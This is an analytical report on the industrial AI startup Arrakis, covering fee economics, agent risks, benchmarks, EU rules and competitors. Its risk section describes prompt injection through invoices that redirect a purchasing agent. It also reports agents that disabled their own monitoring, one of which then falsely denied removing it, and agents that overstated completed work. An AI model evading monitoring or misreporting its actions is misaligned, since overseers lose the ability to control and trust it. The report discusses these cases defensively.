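Arrakis usually ties about half its fees to reaching a particular performance target, according to Kahn. De Rycker writes only of "a significant portion". F4 Fund's *Arrakis partners with industrial enterprises to build AI Agents* says customers "only pay for the value our Agents deliver", which would make the whole fee depend on results. Kahn's figure is the best guide because it is the most specific and comes from Quintanilla. Arrakis hasn't published a contract, named a target or explained what the other half pays for.

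A fee tied to results partly insures the customer against failure and partly tests the supplier's confidence. A supplier that expects to fail should refuse the deal because it would lose money. Agreeing to the fee is a weaker sign of confidence from a startup with $38 million in the bank, which may accept a likely loss to win a well-known customer.

The following contract is invented. The customer agrees to pay $1 million, of which $500,000 is due in any case and $500,000 only if the agent reaches the target. The project costs Arrakis $800,000. If p is the chance of reaching the target, Arrakis breaks even on average when

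$500,000 + p × $500,000 = $800,000

p = $300,000 ÷ $500,000 = 60%

The next table shows the average profit or loss for other costs and chances.

| Cost of the project | 40% chance | 60% chance | 80% chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | +$200,000 | +$300,000 | +$400,000 | 0% |
| $650,000 | +$50,000 | +$150,000 | +$250,000 | 30% |
| $800,000 | −$100,000 | $0 | +$100,000 | 60% |
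| $950,000 | −$250,000 | −$150,000 | −$50,000 | 90% |

Every extra $50,000 of cost raises the chance of success needed to break even by ten percentage points. Cost control therefore matters as much as technical success, and a few more weeks of engineers' time can turn a profitable contract into an unprofitable one. At a 60% chance of success, Arrakis would have to set the conditional part of its fee at about $833,000 to earn as much on average as it would from a fixed fee of $1 million. The customer would then pay up to $1.33 million, with the amount above $1 million covering the option to pay less if the project fails.

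With only five customers, Arrakis could lose money in a given year even if its contracts are profitable on average. With five of these contracts at $800,000 each and a 60% chance of success on each, it would need to reach three targets to avoid a loss. About 32% of the time, it would reach two or fewer and lose at least $500,000. About 9% of the time, it would reach one or none and lose at least $1 million. With an 80% chance of success on each contract, the risk of any loss would drop to about 6%. The calculation treats the projects as independent, but a fault in the shared platform could hurt several at once, which would make very good and very bad years more likely.

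The timing of payment is also a problem, because each project leaves Arrakis $300,000 short until someone has measured the result. Twenty projects at once would tie up $6 million, or about 16% of the money it has raised. Short projects would tie up money for less time, and the company promises "measurable impact within weeks" in its press release, which 01net published as *Arrakis Comes out of Stealth With $38M*. But in a factory, the J-curve that McElheran and her co-authors found could delay the payment.

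### Agreeing on the starting point

To measure an improvement, Arrakis and the customer must first agree on a baseline, the performance before the agent started. Suppose a company's purchases normally take 20 days but took 30 last quarter because two managers were ill. The company calls Arrakis, and they agree on a target of 20 days. The managers come back, the average returns to 20 days, and the customer owes $500,000 for an agent that may have done nothing. This problem is common because companies tend to look for help just after a bad period.

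The baseline can also hurt the supplier. If the engineers spot a pointless approval in the first week and the customer drops it before measurement starts, the baseline will already include the easiest part of the improvement. A fair contract would use at least a year of records from before the first meeting and specify the kinds of purchase it covers. Many industrial companies don't have such records, though. For example, a company that saw its cash flow only once a month can't tell how accurate its daily figures used to be.

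### Separating the agent's effect from everything else

A comparison group helps with other changes. Imagine that a manufacturer introduces the agent at one plant and not at a similar one. Purchases at the first plant fall from 20 days to eight, while those at the second fall from 20 to 15 because head office has simplified the forms everywhere. The agent's share is the difference between the two improvements:

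(20 − 8) − (20 − 15) = 7 days

A contract that pays for the full 12 days overpays Arrakis, unless its engineers suggested the new forms. Paying for only the seven days requires the customer to leave a comparable plant without the agent for months. Many customers will therefore prefer the cruder 12-day measure.

The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined. The engineer proposed a design in which some AI agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from less than 60% to 80%. The account of this project doesn't mention an outcome-based fee. If there had been one, the bank could have argued that its own staff had done much of the work, and OpenAI could have replied that those staff had been stuck before its engineer joined.

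The customer also controls part of the result. If its IT department takes three months to grant access, the agent may miss the target through no fault of Arrakis. If the customer owes $500,000 only when purchasing time falls by 50%, it also has a financial incentive to move slowly once the agent has reached 48%. With a sliding scale, such as $10,000 for each percentage point up to 50, only $20,000 would depend on the last two points. Trust also helps, which may be another reason Quintanilla does well with family-controlled businesses.

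### What the target leaves out

People paid for one result tend to neglect the others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. A bonus for the measurable tasks makes the worker put more effort into those and, if the tasks compete for the same time, less into the others. A teacher paid according to test scores, for example, may stop teaching material that isn't on the test.

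Purchasing has the same problem. Suppose an Arrakis engineer has 20 days left on the invented contract. Each day spent making the agent faster raises the chance of reaching the target by one percentage point, which brings Arrakis $5,000 on average. Each day spent teaching it to compare suppliers' prices would save the customer $20,000 a year but bring Arrakis nothing. An engineer who wants to maximize Arrakis's income spends all 20 days on speed. Arrakis gains $100,000 on average, and the customer misses out on savings of $400,000 a year.

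The customer could add a second condition, for example that average prices must not rise. This works as long as someone can measure the neglected task. For tasks that nobody can measure well, such as keeping good relations with a supplier, Holmström and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, because it gives the worker no reason to favour the measurable task.

That is an argument for keeping the conditional part of Arrakis's fee small. The fixed half doesn't solve the problem by itself, since Arrakis receives it whatever the engineer does. The hope of a renewed contract probably helps more, because a customer who finds out that prices have gone up won't want a second project.

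### When a conditional fee counts as revenue

Arrakis can't automatically record the whole $1 million as revenue when the customer signs. Under the American accounting standard, ASC 606, a company may record a conditional fee early only if it probably won't have to reverse a significant part of that revenue later. The international standard, IFRS 15, has a very similar rule. A 60% chance with no track record is unlikely to be enough, so Arrakis would normally wait until it has reached the target or is close to certain to reach it.

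In the hypothetical project, the company would record $500,000 in revenue and $800,000 in costs in the first year, a loss of $300,000. If the agent reaches the target the following year, the company would record another $500,000 in revenue at almost no cost. Neither year gives a fair picture of the business. Palantir, by contrast, generally spreads its revenue evenly over the length of a contract.

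Investors should therefore ask what a startup means by "contracted revenue". Five contracts like this one have a face value of $5 million, but only $2.5 million is certain. As Arrakis completes more projects, it can use its success rate to justify recording some of the fees earlier.

### How other companies charge

Palantir also ties its prices to value, but it bases them on an advance estimate of what its software will produce. Customers pay for the subscription whether or not they get that value, though many contracts let them cancel early. Palantir takes its risk at the start, because it still generally runs pilots at its own expense. Arrakis's method is easier on a small company in one respect, because its customers pay something from the beginning.

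Galileo Research describes a deployment startup with terms closer to Arrakis's. Part of the startup's fee depends on results, and the customer also pays recurring licence fees for the platform. The share of the fee that depends on results and the events that trigger payment are not public.

Payment by result is simplest when the results are small and numerous. When Intercom, which makes customer-service software, launched its AI agent Fin in 2023, it charged $0.99 for each customer question the agent resolved. (The price may have changed since.) A company with 100,000 questions a month doesn't need to negotiate a baseline for each, and Intercom's income doesn't depend on a few yes-or-no targets. Someone still has to define success. Intercom also counted a question as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, which includes some people who gave up.

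Arrakis could charge this way for some work, perhaps a few dollars for each purchase order that goes through without a correction. Unlike a fee for meeting a one-time target, this would spread its risk over thousands of orders and keep revenue coming in after the first project. Once an agent has cut purchasing time from 20 days to two, little is left to improve, and the customer will ask what it is paying for in the second year. A licence fee is the obvious way to keep earning from that customer, but Arrakis has not disclosed whether it charges one.

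## What can go wrong when AI agents act in industrial operations?

The damage an AI agent can do depends mostly on which systems it can access. If an agent enters a wrong amount in a cash-flow spreadsheet, someone can correct it, usually before anyone acts on it. If an agent orders 1,000 pumps instead of 100, the company may have to pay for the extra 900. An agent connected to operational technology could open a valve at the wrong moment and injure someone.

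Arrakis's known work is relatively safe. The shipping company's agent fills in a spreadsheet, and operators correct it. The purchasing agents are closer to committing a customer to a purchase, although Arrakis hasn't said whether they send orders themselves or prepare them for a buyer. In the press release, as published by 01net, Arrakis promises agents that "execute mission-critical operations", so it evidently wants them to act as well as advise.

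No published account of Arrakis mentions an accident, a costly error or a security breach. This is weak evidence of safety, because nearly all the coverage is about the funding and the customers are unnamed.

Engineers often sort an industrial company's computers with the Purdue Model, which runs from sensors and motors at level 0, through controllers and control rooms, to office systems at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the American cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, places language models mainly at levels 4 and 5. At lower levels, companies mostly use predictive models, for example to check sensor readings for early signs of a fault.

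Arrakis could move into field operations without going below level 4. Motive, an American company that sells software to trucking fleets, launched agents in October 2026 that contact drivers and create maintenance work orders (Furrier, 2026, *Motive brings agentic AI to physical operations*). Motive has not published independently validated results for them. Such an agent never operates a truck's controls, but whether a mechanic checks the brakes this week depends on a work order. If the agent mistakes that order for a duplicate and closes it, the truck goes out with worn brakes. Once Arrakis's agents dealt with field crews, their mistakes would therefore be more serious, even if the agents never sent a command to a machine.

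### Wrong entries that look right

Language models sometimes invent facts, and in a database an invented fact looks just like a real one. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), IBM's test of maintenance agents, includes a question that could lead an agent to make this mistake. The agent has to predict a week's energy use for a chiller, a machine that cools a building. The chiller was off during the preceding days, so the power readings are all zero, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough data. If the agent gives a number anyway, a maintenance planner could easily believe it.

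The next program or agent then treats the number as fact. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies how instability spreads this way, using the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each decides every week how much to order from the next one up. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries typically take two weeks.

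The researchers had AI agents play all four roles in 30 runs of 25 weeks each, with identical customer demand in every run. The retailer's orders hardly differed between runs. The wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed the most. The differences also grew over time, because an odd order in one week changes the stock the agent has the next week.

With GPT-5 mini and no special setup, the agents ran the chain for an average of 33% less than teams of students had, and the best configuration cost up to 80% less. But GPT-5 mini's worst run cost 8,644 in the game's units, more than twice its average of 3,927. Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model, had lower and steadier costs, averaging 1,585, with a worst run of 2,847. A real company gets only one run, so the worst cases matter more to it than the averages suggest.

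Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't make the results steadier. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a sound ordering policy. For example, the models overreacted to shortages or failed to account for goods already on their way.

### Corrections that turn into bad rules

Arrakis's system is supposed to learn from operators' corrections, so it could treat a temporary correction as permanent. Suppose a factory uses five bearings a day and its supplier normally delivers in 10 days. During a strike, delivery takes 40 days, and a planner corrects the agent's estimate. If the system stores 40 days as the supplier's usual delivery time, it will keep 200 bearings in stock or on order after the strike instead of 50. At $200 each, the extra 150 tie up $30,000.

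This kind of mistake can last for years because nobody looks for the cause when the factory never runs out of bearings. Testing the rule on earlier orders would help only if those orders included normal months. A simpler precaution is to store the reason for each correction and a date on which someone has to confirm it.

A rule can also become outdated without anyone making a mistake. CISA warns that models may become less accurate when a production process changes. Similarly, a rule about delivery times can be wrong after the supplier moves its warehouse.

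### Hostile text and wide permissions

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it works on as text, and it can't always tell them apart. Attackers exploit this by hiding instructions in a document, which is known as prompt injection. AI agents that handle purchasing are particularly exposed because they read emails and invoices from outside the company. An invoice might contain an instruction to change the sender's bank details, and an agent may make the change without phoning the supplier to check, as a clerk probably would.

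The harm an agent can do depends on its permissions. An agent that compares invoices with orders only needs permission to read both and report the differences. An engineer in a hurry might instead give it a senior buyer's login, which may also let it approve payments and edit supplier records. The agent would work equally well in a pilot either way, so nobody would notice the extra permissions until something went wrong.

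### What OpenAI's agents did to their monitoring

An agent can misuse broad permissions even when no attacker is involved. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its own agents, both doing routine programming work, had weakened the systems that monitor for misbehaviour.

The first agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, was repairing a testing system on 3 October. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agent took this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, was moving a program and removed its monitoring to match the code it was using as a template. It then told the user it had removed nothing. OpenAI discovered this on 6 October.

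Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. OpenAI says the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, where the agents persisted too long in trying to finish the job, but it has no satisfying explanation yet. It is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

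These agents were writing code inside an AI company, so the disclosure doesn't show how often a purchasing agent would do something similar. In an industrial version of the first case, a planner might tell an agent not to email a supplier over a holiday, and the agent might also hold back an automatic warning about a faulty batch of parts.

The false denial matters just as much to a company that relies on agents' reports. In about 881 runs of AssetOpsBench, an industrial test, Patel and colleagues also counted 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed. A customer therefore needs a record of actions from the purchasing system itself that the agent can't edit.

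### Losing the skill to check

CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. In an office, this could go unnoticed. A new employee who has only ever approved the agent's entries may not know roughly what a port visit costs, as someone who has filled in a cash-flow spreadsheet for ten years would. Arrakis's system learns from corrections, so it would also have less to learn from as experienced operators leave.

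Too many false alarms cause a related problem. Suppose an agent watches 1,000 machines, of which 10 are about to fail. It correctly warns about nine of them and wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of the other 990:

990 × 0.05 = 49.5 false alarms

9 ÷ (9 + 49.5) = 15% of alarms are real

If mechanics find nothing wrong after five out of six alerts from an AI agent, they will soon stop hurrying to respond. Its developer could still truthfully say the agent detects 90% of failures, so CISA recommends comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real ones.

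CISA also recommends training staff to check AI output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. When an agent fills in a spreadsheet, operators could fill in a few lines themselves each week before they see its version. This would keep them in practice and let the company track the agent's error rate.

### How reliable are industrial agents?

In published tests from 2025 and 2026, agents failed at industrial tasks too often to work without checks. One of these tests, AssetOpsBench, has 141 questions and tasks about four chillers and two air-handling units in a real data centre. An agent might have to find a machine's past faults, analyse its sensor readings or plan its maintenance. Patel and colleagues developed the tasks with reliability engineers over 18 months. They used another language model to grade the results, after comparing its judgement with experts'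 on 40 tasks.

The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when a supervising agent chose each step after seeing the previous result, but only 38% when the system had to plan all the steps in advance. Letting the specialised agents ask the supervising agent for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

The type of equipment made an even bigger difference. In further tests of the same general design, the agents got more than 90% right on 42 tasks from a system in production, but completed only 26.7% of tasks about a metro train's compressor. An agent therefore needs new tests for each kind of equipment.

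Some failures come from how a company stores its data. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) describes a test of GPT-4 models on 139 of the AssetOpsBench tasks, with the records organised in a database that links each machine to its sensors, faults and repairs. The models only had to write queries, and the database did the searching and counting. The success rate rose from the published 65% to between 82% and 83%. The researchers' company makes the database, and the method did worse on forecasting tasks, but the result makes sense because ordinary software counts more reliably than a language model.

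In *SupChain-Bench*, Guan, Liu and Cao (2026) asked agents to investigate problems with orders, such as a cancellation, by looking up records in a simulated supply-chain database. Some investigations took more than 30 steps. The score measured whether the agent retrieved the right information, so an agent could score well and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

| Test | Model and release date | Conditions | Score |
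|---|---|---|---|
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Chooses step by step | 65% |
| AssetOpsBench | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Plans everything first | 38% |
| SupChain-Bench | GPT-5, August 2025 | No written procedure | 36% |
| SupChain-Bench | GPT-5, August 2025 | Written procedure | 85% |
| SupChain-Bench | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Written procedure | 35% |
| SupChain-Bench | Kimi K2 (open-weight), July 2025 | Written procedure | 10% |

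GPT-5's improvement supports sending engineers to write down how a customer does things. The other results suggest that a company could run into problems if it changes models later. None of the open-weight models scored above 34%, even when given the procedure, and many models stopped before they had finished.

Long tasks are hard partly because each step adds another chance of failure. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, completes a 20-step task only about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would have to get 99.95% of the steps right.

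All the models in the table are more than a year old, and today's would probably do better. But newer models still often fail at tasks in business software. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* leaderboard with 51.1%. The leaderboard covers office tasks in eight business areas and also includes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These tasks aren't industrial, and the score can't be compared directly with those in the table.

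A success rate can also include tasks that an agent completed by breaking rules. For example, an agent might get a part delivered on time by ordering it from a supplier that the company has banned. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes another test, which for this reason counts only the objectives an agent meets without violating any guardrails. Arrakis's customers could measure their own agents the same way.

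### Keeping agents away from the controls

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Their guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and is not legally binding.

The guidance also recommends sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way in. In a power station, the control system could copy its temperature readings to a separate server every minute. An agent could read the copies and suggest a repair, but neither the agent nor an attacker who took it over would have a connection through which to change a setting.

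Where AI does influence the controls, CISA wants people involved in critical decisions. It acknowledges that a problem can still escalate before an operator notices it, so companies should set safe limits in advance and be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They should also test a system away from live equipment first and, before buying AI, ask whether an established technology would do the job.

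Some of CISA's advice applies directly to suppliers like Arrakis. CISA suggests contracts that let the operator switch off AI features and specify how the supplier may use operational data. It also says suppliers should tell customers when they find signs that their AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. For a supplier with five customers, that would mean telling the other four about a fault found at one. Arrakis hasn't published its policy on this.

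### Limits on an agent that places orders

A purchasing agent needs fewer precautions than one in a power station, but the same principles apply. It should be able to read stock levels and create orders, but not add suppliers or change their bank details. It should have its own login, so that the log shows whether the agent or a buyer placed an order. CISA makes the same recommendation for operational technology.

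As a safeguard, a person can approve an agent's actions, but approving every one is slow. If a company places 1,000 orders a month and a buyer spends three minutes checking each, that takes 50 hours a month and brings back some of the waiting that Arrakis says it removes. If the 200 largest orders account for 90% of spending, checking only those takes 10 hours.

The company also needs a cap on the agent's total spending, because an agent could mistakenly place the same small order 50 times. Long and colleagues tested such a cap in the Beer Game. Limiting agents' orders to a budget cut total costs by 25% with GPT-5 mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. The cap stopped the models from placing huge orders after running out of stock, though it didn't improve their judgment.

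Model providers also offer some protection. OpenAI monitors certain requests from its business customers for signs that an agent is acting against people's intentions, and can stop some of those conversations. However, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the system can miss problems and advises customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. An agent may also finish an action before the monitoring raises a concern, and stopping the agent doesn't reverse it. For example, someone would still have to cancel an order already sent to a supplier.

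Arrakis plans to move customers from OpenAI's models to open-weight ones. OpenAI doesn't monitor models that run on a customer's own computers, so Arrakis or the customer would have to provide the monitoring instead. The cost of that monitoring would count against the savings from cheaper tokens.

Companies can arrange a manual fallback most easily when they first start using an agent. The shipping company's operators still work in a spreadsheet they know, so they could presumably fill it in themselves for a week if the agent failed. That will be harder in a few years if the company has cut the staff who used to do it.

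### What the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI mainly according to its use, so the same language model can be almost unregulated in one system and subject to strict duties in another. An industrial company's AI system can count as high-risk in three main ways.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For example, the Act mentions systems that monitor water pressure. The category also includes AI used as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an independent safety assessment under EU law. Some AI for managing workers is covered too, including systems that evaluate performance or assign tasks based on workers' behaviour or personal traits.

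A system that disconnects an overloaded power line to prevent a fire would normally be high-risk. If it fails, it could endanger people who had no say in whether the grid operator used AI, and no one may have time to intervene. A cash-flow tool at the same company would normally fall outside the high-risk category. It could still cause a serious loss if the company missed a loan payment, but the loss would fall mainly on the company, which chose the tool and whose staff could check the figures first.

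For the same reason, Arrakis's known projects are probably not high-risk. But an agent used in field operations could be, even if it isn't connected to machinery. An agent that sends the nearest driver to a customer uses only location, but one that gives the best routes to drivers with the best safety records assigns work according to behaviour. A small change like this to a dispatching agent could make it high-risk.

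Suppliers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep technical records, and design the systems to log events and allow human oversight. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them. Many of these duties resemble CISA's advice, but they will be legally binding in the EU.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for the listed uses, which include power grids and managing workers, now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market or in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly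 afterwards. If a logistics company began using a high-risk dispatching agent in January 2027, the agent could stay exempt, but a major redesign in 2028 would bring it under the duties.

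## Who competes with Arrakis, and what sets it apart?

Arrakis competes with Palantir, the large consultancies, the service companies that OpenAI and Anthropic have set up, and a growing number of startups. For almost every advantage it claims, at least one of these rivals offers something similar and often has far more money. Its ties to family-controlled companies would probably be the hardest advantage for a richer rival to copy.

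Arrakis's $38 million is about a hundredth of what OpenAI's deployment company started with, and a fortieth of what investors have committed to Anthropic's. Palantir took in that much revenue every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. But a single project doesn't need billions, because two or three good engineers can build a purchasing agent. Extra funding matters more when it lets a rival run pilots for free, outbid Arrakis for engineers, or wait two years for a customer to pay.

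### Palantir

Palantir launched its main product for language models, the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), in 2023. AIP works with Foundry, Palantir's older software for combining a company's data. Both use what Palantir calls an ontology, a map of the things in the business that its staff would recognise, such as ships, suppliers and orders, and the actions a person or program may take on each. If a delivery is late, an agent in AIP can follow the links from the order to the production runs that need the parts. It can then propose a new date or, if it has permission, enter one. Customers can choose among models from several suppliers, so AIP is model-agnostic too.

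Quintanilla told Kahn that Palantir is "a fantastic company" with "a very hefty price point" and technology that is "starting to become legacy", because Palantir didn't originally build it for AI. His argument about price is stronger, since Palantir's average customer paid about $4.7 million in 2025. A family-owned manufacturer with $500,000 to spend on one purchasing agent is not an obvious Palantir customer.

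Calling Foundry "legacy" is harder to defend. It is older than today's language models, but an agent needs combined data, permissions and a record of its actions, and Palantir has spent two decades building these. Palantir's revenue also nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which would be unusual if the product were going out of date. Governments supply more than half of that revenue, though, so the growth is weaker evidence of what industrial companies prefer.

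A better version of Quintanilla's point is that mapping a whole business takes work before anyone benefits, while Arrakis could start from one spreadsheet that the shipping company already used. But if Arrakis adds purchasing, planning and supplier correspondence for the same customer, its agents will need shared definitions of terms such as "order" and "ship". Arrakis would then have to build something like an ontology itself.

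### Consultancies and the billable hour

Consulting firms such as Accenture and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) are also moving into industrial AI. Quintanilla argues that they often still have an incentive to charge for consultants' hours or outsourced labour, so they lose income if software does the work faster.

Eddie Siegel, the technology chief of Anthropic's services company, Ode, makes the same argument in *The billable hour has a Claude Code problem* (Neely, 2026). When an AI coding tool halves the time each project takes, a firm that bills by the hour earns half as much per project and needs twice as many projects to keep its income steady. At $200 an hour, for example, a 1,000-hour project brings in $200,000, and a 500-hour project brings in $100,000.

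A consultancy can solve this part of the problem by charging a fixed $200,000, which lets it keep the benefit of working faster. Finding work for its staff is harder. Siegel says Ode took over a project from a firm that had more than 30 people on it, and for a long time staffed it with only two engineers and a part-time product manager. He has an obvious interest in the comparison, and the two teams may not have done quite the same work. But if he is even roughly right, a large consultancy has to win many more projects or employ fewer people, which is not a problem for a company with 15 employees.

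The consultancies' main advantage is that they already have the customers. Companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, according to Fortune (2026), and consultancies earn much of the services spending. If Accenture already maintains a manufacturer's purchasing software, it knows the data and has the access rights, and the manufacturer may be able to add an agent to an existing contract. Arrakis first has to be approved as a new supplier.

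The AI companies also seem to think they need consultancies. 赵 reports that OpenAI is putting $150 million into a partner network that includes BCG, Bain and Accenture. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes Accenture, Deloitte and PwC as leading the work for the world's largest companies. So Accenture can offer its customers both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

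### OpenAI's and Anthropic's service companies

OpenAI (2026) launched the OpenAI Deployment Company in May with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, led by the private equity firm TPG. OpenAI owns a majority of the company and also agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting and engineering firm, to give it about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Buying a second company, Northslope, raised the number of engineers to several hundred, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope*. Northslope's founders came from Palantir, as did two of Arrakis's founders.

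The company works much as Arrakis does. It first studies where AI could help a customer most, then picks a few workflows with the customer's managers. Its engineers build the system inside the customer's organisation and connect it to the data and software there. The main difference is that the engineers connect OpenAI's models.

OpenAI's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, all potential customers for OpenAI's company. It doesn't have to serve them all, and it can put a large team on any customer it particularly wants. If it did spread $4 billion evenly over all 2,000, each would get $2 million, compared with the $7.5 million Arrakis has raised for each of its five customers.

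Tomoro's customers include the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games developer Supercell. Tesco and Virgin Atlantic have large physical operations, but none of the three is a manufacturer or an energy company. 赵 reports that after the Northslope deal, the deployment company was still choosing its own first customers and planned to favour long-standing OpenAI clients. The bank BBVA, whose credit tool improved with an OpenAI engineer's help, is a founding partner of the deployment company, so it isn't an independent source.

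Anthropic announced its own services company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs a week before OpenAI did. It named the company Ode in July, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*. Investors have committed $1.5 billion. *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026) reports that Ode bought the startup Fractional AI, whose founders now run Ode, and then Casper Studios. According to MarketScale, Ode employs 100 engineers, more than half of them former founders.

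Like OpenAI's company, Ode can reach customers through its owners. Blackstone's president, Jon Gray, says Ode will work for businesses in Blackstone's portfolio "and beyond". His statement appears on the website of GIC, a Singaporean state investor that also backs the venture. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* reports that Anthropic wants to develop templates that engineers can reuse from one company to the next. Arrakis hopes to grow the same way.

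Ode has several dozen customers, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an AI-written French summary of a report in The Information. One is LogicGate, which sells software for managing risk. For a fixed fee of a few million dollars, Ode built it an agent that cut the time to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or fewer, a reduction of at least 25%. Arrakis claims a much larger reduction, 90%, in purchasing, but it has not published the customer's name or the starting point.

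LogicGate is a software company, and another known customer, Citrin Cooperman, is an accounting firm. Anthropic mentioned mid-sized manufacturers among the companies it wants to help, but the worked example in its announcement was a group of medical practices. Anthropic is also planning a consultancy in London and Berlin with the private equity firm Hg, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The consultancy is due to launch by the end of 2026 and will mainly target business-software companies and other white-collar industries, even though it will open in one of Arrakis's home cities.

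So far, the model makers seem to be going mostly after desk work at office-based companies. This gives Arrakis time but not much protection, because a team that can build a purchasing agent for a hospital group could probably build one for a shipping company.

Olivier Godement, OpenAI's head of business products, invested in Arrakis even though OpenAI controls a direct rival. He invested personally, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI supports Arrakis or has agreed not to compete with it. He may think the market has room for many suppliers, or he may have liked the founders. Given his job, Arrakis would still be wise to keep its customer plans from him.

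### AI for designing products

PhysicsX and Prometheus work on the engineering of physical products. PhysicsX's software speeds up simulation. A conventional simulation of the air flowing around a turbine blade can take hours, but a model trained on thousands of earlier simulations can estimate the result in seconds, so engineers can try many more shapes. PhysicsX raised $300 million in June 2026 at a valuation of nearly $2.5 billion, according to The Next Web. That is about 18 times Arrakis's valuation. Prometheus, backed by Jeff Bezos, aims to automate engineering more broadly, and Kahn puts its valuation in the tens of billions of dollars.

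Quintanilla says that if Prometheus worked with Airbus, it would do the core engineering that Arrakis leaves to others. The distinction is reasonable today, because an engineer choosing a wing shape and a buyer chasing a late delivery use different software and data. Airbus could hire both Prometheus and Arrakis.

The boundary between design and purchasing may be harder to keep over time. If an engineer changes a bracket from aluminium to titanium, the buyer needs a new supplier, price and delivery date. A company whose AI proposed the change already has most of the information needed to start the purchase. Prometheus could afford to build or buy an agent for that, but Arrakis could hardly start designing aircraft.

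Other companies are already expanding. Mistral, which supplies open-weight models to Arrakis, bought the industrial AI company Emmi to strengthen its offer to manufacturers. Limitless Labs, an Israeli startup whose software programs the computer-controlled machines that cut parts, raised $20 million in a Series A co-led by Dell and Square Peg, according to *Limitless Labs raises $20M to bring AI to the factory floor* (Dina, 2026). Its software is already used on parts for Blue Origin and Formula One, so it is closer to the factory floor than anything Arrakis has made public.

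### The startups closest to Arrakis

Magentic's work is the most similar to Arrakis's. It is also based in London, and it automates purchasing decisions for manufacturers. According to Disrupts' *Magentic raises $18M to deploy AI workforces in global manufacturing*, Felicis and Sequoia backed its Series A. Arrakis reports its best result in purchasing, so the two could easily compete for the same customers.

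Ciridae, an American startup, has the most similar pitch. It even calls what it builds "AI operating systems", according to de la Maza in *Ciridae Raises $20M for AI Operating Systems*. Its staff work closely with customers, mostly companies owned by private equity firms, to rebuild workflows around AI. Ciridae says it reached a high seven-figure revenue run-rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, within six months of its first sale. It also says it brought in more cash than it spent. If that is accurate, a company with about half of Arrakis's funding has shown that this kind of work can pay for itself, at least while the company is small.

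Munich-based Atira prepares bids for manufacturers. A request for a fire engine or a railway machine can run to thousands of pages. Atira's agents read it, flag requirements the manufacturer can't meet, and draft the technical documents and price options. If no document answers a question, the agent sends the question to an expert over Microsoft Teams. A person then has to confirm each answer, with its sources on screen.

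*German AI startup Atira raises $17.5 million to unclog the paperwork bottleneck* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Atira has about 15 customers, all using the system in production. Five of them have more than 100 users each. The machine maker Chiron says it now processes requests 80% faster, and the railway-equipment maker Robel reports saving 95 hours per request. A former Chiron chief executive has invested in Atira, so Chiron's endorsement deserves some caution, but both companies let Atira use their names.

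On published evidence, Atira is ahead of Arrakis. Both have about 15 employees, but Atira has three times as many customers and less than half the funding. It began selling in November 2025, two months before Arrakis existed, and it sells much the same product to each customer, which takes less new work than a custom project. Each Arrakis customer may pay more, though, and a purchasing or cash-flow system could spread to more departments than bidding software can.

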